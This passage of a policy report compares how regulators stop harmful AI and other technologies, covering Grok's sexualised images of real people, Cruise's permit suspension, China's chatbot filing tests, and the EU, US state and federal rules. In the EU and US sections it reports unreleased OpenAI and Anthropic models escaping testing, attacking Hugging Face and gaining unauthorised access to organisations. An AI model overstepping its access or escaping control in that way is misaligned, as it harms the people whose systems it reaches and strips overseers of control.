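Most of the Garante's grounds for the ChatGPT order concerned privacy, but it also cited the protection of children at the time, and the missing age check was easy to confirm. The order counts as a safety stop on that ground, though a weak one, because OpenAI could satisfy that part of the order by asking users their age.

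### Grok's images of real people

The Grok case was about safety from the start. Users of X, Musk's social media platform, can ask Grok's account questions or tell it to alter a picture. Just before Christmas 2025, X added an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on the platform, according to an AFP report carried by Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly.

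Use of the tool grew sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Two groups then estimated how many were sexual. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), describes both methods.

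| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to about 8 January |
| Method | One AI model found images of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
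| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The estimates differ partly because the Center, a British nonprofit, counted more kinds of people over a slightly longer period. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised". Neither estimate shows how many of the people pictured had objected, or would have. The Center's total could include both a user who put himself in swimming trunks as a joke and a woman whom a stranger had digitally undressed.

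The figure for children is less certain than the others because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true total could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center counted sexualised images of children, some of which may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

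The research group AI Forensics separately studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026). The three groups used different samples and definitions, but all found very large numbers of sexualised images. Even a tenth of the lowest estimate would be about 180,000 images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos, hosted 43,000 of them at its peak.

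### What xAI restricted, and what still worked

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying customers could create them as before.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, the first countries to do so. On 14 January California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. Hours later X confirmed that it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It would also block users from generating new images of real people in underwear or swimwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to GB News' *Ofcom STILL investigating X's AI chatbot despite social media platform taking action*.

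Users had pressed a button that X provided and asked for what they wanted in plain words. They hadn't needed a jailbreak, which is what Musk described when he suggested that unexpected results might come from "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts.

The new limits did not work reliably at first. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people in swimwear, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images even when testers said the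 people in them had not consented.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gave a more favourable account of the app in its October 2026 update. It said that after it contacted xAI in January, the company stopped people from using the standalone service to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. This appears to conflict with what the Times found on 22 January, unless the company made the change after that date or only for British users. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, later prevented people in the UK from making or viewing pornographic images with Grok and from having sexually explicit conversations with its "companion" chatbots.

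These restrictions amount to a partial rollback, made in stages and under pressure. The company removed some uses of a released feature but left the rest of the product running, and there is no sign that it paused all image editing while it worked on a fix. Google had taken that kind of step in 2024, when it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people because of a much less harmful fault.

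### The blocks in Asia and the slower cases in Britain and Europe

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first governments to block Grok. They acted within about two weeks of the surge and said they were protecting women and children. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to X and xAI, and found from their replies that the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse after it had happened. The Philippines also blocked Grok in mid-January and restored access about a week later. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia lifted its own, with conditions, on 1 February.

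National blocks also protect people from seeing images better than from appearing in them. Indonesians lost every harmless use of Grok, while a user in another country could still upload a photograph of an Indonesian woman.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, moved quickly at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. If X has broken the law, Ofcom can order it to take specific steps and fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom would have to ask a court to block the site, and the court could do so only in the most serious cases of continuing violations.

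The Act also covers only part of what Grok does. It regulates services where users share content with each other, so it applied when Grok posted an image on X. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app, where a user talks only to the chatbot. Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, began investigating X and xAI the same day, including whether they had built in adequate safeguards. Data protection law could therefore apply to the images made in the app that Ofcom could not investigate.

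On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content after X fixed a separate weakness in how it kept pornography from children. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with another update due by the end of the year. After nine months, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X.

The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not reached a decision by early December, according to Vergnolle. The case also prompted an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, which took effect on 2 December while the investigation was still open.

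In addition to California's investigation, Bonta sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent, and any sexual images of children. Such a letter is a threat to sue, and xAI could have contested it in court. French prosecutors are using criminal law. They suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. They have not proved this.

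Regulators that blocked the service got new safeguards within weeks, while those trying to prove a violation were still investigating eleven months later. But X had introduced its main restrictions by 14 January, when Britain had opened a case but not decided it, and the EU had not yet opened one. The threat of enforcement probably mattered more than any formal decision, although public anger and the blocks in Asia came at the same time, and outsiders can't separate their effects.

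### Did anyone review the image tool before launch?

No public evidence shows that anyone at X or xAI reviewed the safety of Grok's image editing before its release or had the power to delay it. X has published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle, who studied them, found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post article, based on internal documents, which reported that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

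This fault was easy to predict. Websites for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, and xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for its video generator in 2025. A tester could have found the problem by uploading one photograph and typing one sentence. xAI may have reviewed the tool without publishing the result, and even a small team could have objected. If a reviewer did run that test, someone still decided to release the tool.

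Regulators may eventually establish what happened, because British and EU law both required X to assess the risks first. Mann (2026) reported in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that a platform in Britain must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission said it was examining whether X had prepared a special risk report on Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them. If X cannot produce these documents, regulators could penalise it for skipping the assessment without having to determine how many of the images were illegal.

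Ofcom has begun to use this duty elsewhere, opening an investigation on 6 October into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of its Instagram Instants feature before launching it. The duty is still weaker than a requirement to get approval before launch, because the company writes its own assessment and decides for itself whether to go ahead. Ofcom can punish a company for a careless launch, but it normally finds out about the launch after the public does.

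## Permits before launch: Cruise's driverless cars and China's chatbots

Ofcom spent most of 2026 trying to establish whether X had broken the law over Grok. A regulator that issues permits has a stronger position, because companies need a permit to operate and the regulator can revoke it. California used this power in 2023 against Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. China requires most public chatbots to pass an assessment before launch, and for two weeks in 2024 India told developers to ask the government for permission first.

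### Cruise and the accident of 2 October 2023

Cruise needed permission from two state agencies. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering driverless cars for public use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise charge for rides at any hour across San Francisco. The city had asked for safety requirements first, according to *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). About a week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the company halved its fleet at the DMV's request.

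On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose findings Cruise published. Staff meant to show officials the full video, but connection problems sometimes interrupted it. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody told the officials the car had dragged the woman, because Cruise preferred to let the "video speak for itself".

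Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It did not add it in a second report ten days after the accident, according to the Department of Justice. The DMV said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency, according to the software engineer Dan Luu's summary of the Quinn Emanuel report.

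Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. But Cruise had hired the firm, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that General Motors was also a client and that the firm's report omits General Motors' internal discussions. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

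### What the permit let the DMV do

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, immediately and with no end date. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites the department's power to act when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety". The DMV also relied on rules covering companies that misrepresent safety information, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver.

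Because Cruise needed a permit, the California DMV could stop its cars without first establishing a breach. If the state had only imposed a general duty to operate safely, the DMV would probably have had to investigate, establish a breach and perhaps go to court while the cars kept driving. Cruise then had to satisfy the DMV before it could return, so any delay cost the company money instead of exposing the public to more risk. The DMV told Cruise what steps it had to take to apply for reinstatement. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no such list with its Fable 5 order, which had no permit system behind it.

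The rule on misrepresentation is just as useful, because a regulator that depends on a company's own reports can't judge a risk if the company leaves out the worst part. Under a permit system, the regulator can stop the company for that omission, even before engineers have worked out what went wrong with the car.

Still, the DMV took 22 days to act, partly because Cruise's account was incomplete. Regulators had also issued the permits without finding the fault. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded after a collision. The change might have prevented much of the woman's injury if someone had tested for this situation earlier.

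Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than the fines, which were small. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let it avoid a trial if it kept to the terms. It also paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to the CPUC. After losing the permits, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country within days, its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors cut its funding. In December 2024, having spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

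General Motors blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, so the suspension wasn't the only cause. But Cruise never got its California driverless permits back, while Waymo, its main competitor in San Francisco, kept its permits and continued to grow.

The case also left a better public record than most decisions by AI companies. A CPUC judge directed Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its settlement request, and the company released it in January 2024, according to a filing by Cruise (2024). Outsiders can therefore read what Cruise's staff knew and when, though the report leaves out General Motors.

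### China's assessment and filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers must complete a security assessment and a filing if a service has "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes" (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). That wording is broad enough to cover almost any general chatbot.

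A company needs a full filing if it develops a model, fine-tunes one or runs its own copy. If its app only sends requests to a model that another company has already filed, it can complete a simpler registration with the local authorities. Sabio (2026) explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that systems used only by a company's employees are generally exempt. Generative AI products also need a separate filing for their algorithms, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

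China's filing for generative AI services works as a permit. A provider must complete it before making a service available to the public, according to *Apple Intelligence completes registration for mobile generative AI services in China*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

### Ninety per cent to pass

The current national standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. An English translation, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 types of risk. The assessor, who may work for the company or for an outside evaluator, builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, and updates it at least once a month. The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each type of risk, which gives these totals:

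| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as breach of copyright | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, including health, privacy and reputation | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

The assessor can divide the remaining 870 questions as it likes. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the answers, then repeats the process with software instead of people. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the listed risks.

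A second test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. It uses one bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The assessor asks the model at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

The second set is meant to stop a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. It must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model has to answer acceptable political questions and refuse only the unacceptable ones.

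A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of a sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. After filtering, at least 96% of the training data must pass a manual check and 98% an automated one.

### Political content and physical harm

Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting people to subvert the state, endangering national security or the country's image, and encouraging separatism. Two more, "false and harmful information" and other content that the law prohibits, are vague enough to include political speech. Not all eight risks in this group are political, since it also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography.

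Physical harm gets much less attention. Apart from the promotion of terrorism and violence, the category that most clearly covers it is endangering someone's physical or mental health, and the test needs only 20 questions on that. Because the 90% pass mark applies to the whole test, a model could fail all 20 and still pass.

The list has no separate category for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An assessor could include questions about them under national security or prohibited content, but the standard doesn't require anyone to measure how capable the model is. It does require companies to check for hidden backdoors, audit their code and monitor for malicious inputs. These rules protect the service from attackers, but they would not reveal that a model like Mythos Preview could attack other people's software.

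The standard also has limited legal force. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, and its test methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference". Regulators can still expect companies to follow it before accepting their filings. CSET questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, because Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### Many approvals and no published refusals

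China had approved 64 generative AI services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026) put the total at 748 by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, reported 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 apps and features registered locally. *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (ABC Color, 2026) notes that these figures count services, not models or companies.

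Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They were promoting the city's services to businesses when they said this, and some filings may have taken much longer than the average. The figure also covers only Beijing, though the city has more filed models than anywhere else in China.

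The CAC's notices list the services it has accepted. Few, if any, refusals are public, so outsiders can't work out how many applications fail, or whether they fail over political answers, personal data or missing paperwork. Some companies probably withdraw or revise an application before anyone formally rejects it.

Apple's delay is the best documented. Lack of approval kept Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, out of China for nearly two years, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. In March 2026 a software fault briefly switched the features on for some Chinese users. Apple fixed it and said it was still going through the regulatory process, Ma (2026) reported in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*. On 8 July the CAC registered the service, one of the first seven it approved for phones.

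This delay doesn't count as a safety stop, because neither Apple nor the CAC publicly gave safety as the reason. Apple also had to find Chinese partners to supply some of the technology, and relations between the US and Chinese governments were poor. The case still shows that a regulator can keep a product off the market for a long time without announcing that it has refused approval.

Regulators also act against services that are already running. In a campaign that began in April 2026, they took action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. The campaign targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels on AI-generated material and poisoned training data, so the total doesn't show how many products had launched without permission. Huawei added a filing check to its app store, which makes it harder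 for an unfiled app to reach users.

### Rules for human-like chatbots

The filing test covers individual answers, but some harm builds up over weeks of conversation. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the company behind the companion app Zhumengdao because its characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. On 10 April 2026 five Chinese government departments published separate rules for services that imitate human interaction, in force from 15 July.

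Under these rules, a provider may not deliberately make it hard to tell person from machine, or design a product to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. The rules give special protection to children and older people. A provider must also set safety requirements for every stage from deployment to the end of the service, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

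OpenAI decides for itself whether a poor score on its emotional-reliance tests should stop a launch, whereas the Chinese rules make dependence a legal matter. The rules are hard to apply because companies want people to enjoy a product and come back to it, and encouraging dependence differs from that partly in degree.

Companies withdrew some products before the rules took effect. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike agents that users had customised. Unlike Anthropic in June, the companies had time to change or remove their products, because they got three months' notice. The withdrawals don't show how many of these agents were dangerous, since a company may withdraw a harmless product if checking it costs more than it earns. In September and October, the CAC accepted 133 new filings, only one of them for a humanlike service.

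### India's two-week permission rule

In an advisory on 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or unreliable AI model, and to label such models as fallible. Google's Gemini had recently angered officials with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a general election was weeks away.

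The advisory did not define "under-tested", name a test or set a deadline for the government's answer. A developer couldn't tell whether it needed permission or what evidence would earn it. Start-up founders objected, and on 4 March the minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said the rule was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could create a licensing system without a new law.

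On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels. The government is not known to have refused any model under the original rule. That rule might have stopped a launch like Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India in 2022, but only if Microsoft had considered the model under-tested and said so.

### What a permit can catch, and at what price

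A permit system works better when the regulator can see failures for itself. Cruise's cars drove on public streets, so the collision had witnesses and other agencies investigated it. The DMV still got an incomplete account, but it learned what was missing within three weeks. Chatbot conversations are private, so a regulator may never learn that a chatbot encouraged a delusion or helped someone plan an attack.

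China's test can find forbidden answers to questions that someone has thought to ask. It would probably have missed the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, since excessive agreement is not one of the 31 risks. Under the standard, companies should also organise their own assessments after important updates, so the people who want to launch an update may be the ones who test it. The system covers public services, so it would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face.

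The DMV could stop Cruise in a day, but only after the accident. China reviews chatbots before launch, and an average filing in Beijing takes about two months, which is a long time when the leading developers are only months apart. The wait does less competitive harm if every company faces it, and a small company can avoid most of it by building on an approved model. Users still have to wait for useful products, including those that would have passed on the first day.

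California's approach burdens a careful company less, but a company that loses the regulator's trust can lose its whole business. Companies therefore have a strong reason to report accidents fully, as Cruise learned too late. An AI regulator could borrow this part without copying China's list of forbidden subjects. It could grant permission based on tests for specific dangers, require prompt reports of serious incidents, and suspend permission if the developer leaves out something important.

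## What AI laws now allow a regulator to stop

California could suspend Cruise in a day because the company needed a permit. No authority in the United States or the European Union issues permits for frontier models, so none can veto their release. AI laws written since 2024 give regulators weaker powers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict or recall a model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. California can penalise a developer for breaking rules that the developer itself published, and New York and Illinois have passed related laws. The US federal government has relied mainly on voluntary promises and, once, on an export control.

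### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission, which enforces them through its AI Office, could not do so until 2 August 2026.

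The AI Office can first ask a company for documents. If these aren't enough to tell whether the company is complying, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

The next article lets the Commission request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is "necessary and appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 93*). The Commission may also request extra safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article does not attach that condition to a recall, which is odd, because a recall hurts a company far more than extra safeguards do. The Commission would still have to show that the recall was necessary, and the company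 could challenge it in the EU's courts.

If a company refuses a request from the Commission, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual sales, the fine could be as much as $1.2 billion. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or obstructs an evaluation. These powers make the EU's arrangement regulator-backed, but a developer can launch without the Commission's approval, and the Commission then has to notice the problem and build a case.

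The EU procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June, when the US Commerce Department gave it about 90 minutes and few reasons. The AI Office can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may offer to fix the problem. The Act's preamble, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, also gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's product safety rules. Under those rules, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to respond. That is a long time if a dangerous jailbreak is spreading online, so the Commission would then have to use the exception for urgent cases.

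The code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a check that the company itself carries out before launch. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers who sign can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. Its safety chapter requires a company to decide in advance how much risk it will accept from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company may go ahead with a model only if the risks are within those limits. Otherwise it must act, for example by withholding or withdrawing the model.

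OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If either released a model it had judged unacceptable, the Commission would have a strong case. The case would be much harder to make if the company had set a lax standard or persuaded itself that the model met its standard.

### What the Commission had done by December

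The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

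These requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and unauthorised access to three organisations by Anthropic's models. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models were still in testing and some experts read the law as applying only to models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico). No court has ruled on this interpretation, which fits the purpose of the law but allows the Commission to step in only after the company has lost control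 of the model.

In December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. As of early December, there was no sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92 or asked anyone to restrict one under Article 93.

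The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg warned that even an investigation could raise tensions. Recalling a leading American model would raise them much further.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has been in force since January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework for up to $1 million per violation.

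SB 53 does not let the attorney general block or recall a model. A million-dollar penalty is also very small for a company of Anthropic's size. The larger threat is probably a public lawsuit in which the company would have to explain why it ignored its own safety rules.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, serious wrongdoing by a model acting autonomously, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that flatters users or misreports its work would usually not meet this definition, even if it harmed many people one at a time.

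New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law.

The ban would have given New York a standard to enforce regardless of what a company's own framework allowed. But "unreasonable risk" is vague, and a developer might not have learned what it meant until it lost a lawsuit. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

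Under Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, an auditor can discover that a company failed to follow its framework, which a regulator reading only the company's reports might miss. But the discovery may come months after a release. Anthropic supported all three state laws. Its chief executive, Amodei, describes them as transparency legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and argues that it is now time for binding rules.

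### Which of OpenAI's frameworks the law enforces

California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, so what it can penalise depends on which document counts as that framework. OpenAI has two, the Preparedness Framework and the narrower Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law. Not For Private Gain calls the second "a watered-down version" of the first.

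Besides leaving out the duty to halt development of a Critical model, the governance framework weakens or omits several other rules:

- Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test its models and safeguards. The governance framework says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".
- The Preparedness Framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The governance framework does not.
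- The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the governance framework deals largely with models it releases.

If only the governance framework counts under SB 53, OpenAI could skip its Safety Advisory Group without breaking the law. California's attorney general might argue that the Preparedness Framework counts too, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and it seems to fit that definition. OpenAI could respond that it wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, and a court would have to decide.

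Anthropic did much the same. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which thezvi describes as one submission for the law and another "for real". A reasonable argument for having both is that companies would promise less if every safety promise could lead to a lawsuit, so a separate voluntary document lets them aim higher. But readers may mistake the stricter document for a legal commitment when it is closer to a statement of intent.

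Even a binding framework can be hard to enforce, as a dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex shows. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released the model in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model's hacking ability as High, and the group argued that the company's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, which OpenAI had not put in place.

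OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. No court is known to have ruled on the claim. OpenAI published the narrower governance framework three months later, though there is no evidence that the dispute was the reason.

The critics' reading fit the wording better, but OpenAI knows what it meant, and a court might hesitate to penalise it for an unclear sentence. A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from making them ambiguous. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking a developer to resolve such ambiguities before a launch, when it doesn't yet know which reading will suit it.

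### The White House accord and bills in Congress

President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Amodei wrote that the accord also advocates steps similar to his proposal to embed evaluators in each company.

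Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and relies largely on companies policing themselves, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A company could keep its promise to have a board committee even if the committee approved every launch. The outside auditor is more useful because someone outside the company would know about a bad decision, but the accord gives no public body the power to reverse it.

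Two bills in Congress would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Developers who did not comply would risk a penalty of at least $1 million a day. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Developers who ignored the ban could face 20 years in prison.

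Neither bill had become law by early December. If the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, and Senate Democrats have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects Trump to veto whatever they pass, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a vetoed bill would need many Republican votes to become law.

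A law can also require testing without letting the regulator stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Congress could keep the deadline, which protects developers from a slow agency, but let CAISI extend it when a test finds something serious. The institute suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

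### What the companies proposed in November

In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need safety approval before they can fly, and proposed mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release based on the results, with protection against political favouritism.

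In his essay of 30 November, he extended the idea to models that never reach the public. He argued that the government should be able to block "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" that pose an unacceptable risk, under "a well-defined administrative process" (Stanton). Government agencies, or private testers they license, would carry out the tests. Unlike a rule about releases, this power would cover the period when OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face.

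Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. He proposes a waiting period, possibly 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. Under his plan, a qualified agency could block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator and former Goldman Sachs analyst, calls the combination "close to a license to train" (Parekh (2026), in *AI*).

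Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, is much narrower. The government could block only models that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. An independent evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No other department could suspend the model, TechSpot reported.

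Involving a judge would improve on what happened in June, when Commerce acted alone and kept its reasons secret. But a court hearing takes time, and the draft as reported doesn't cover what happens to the model in the meantime. An automatic hold of a few days would solve this. Another weakness is that the developer may pay the evaluators, even though the draft requires them to stay independent.

David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of trying to burden its competitors. He said its lobbyists wanted the rules to apply to any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. A start-up that adapted a freely available model of that size might then face all the rules, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

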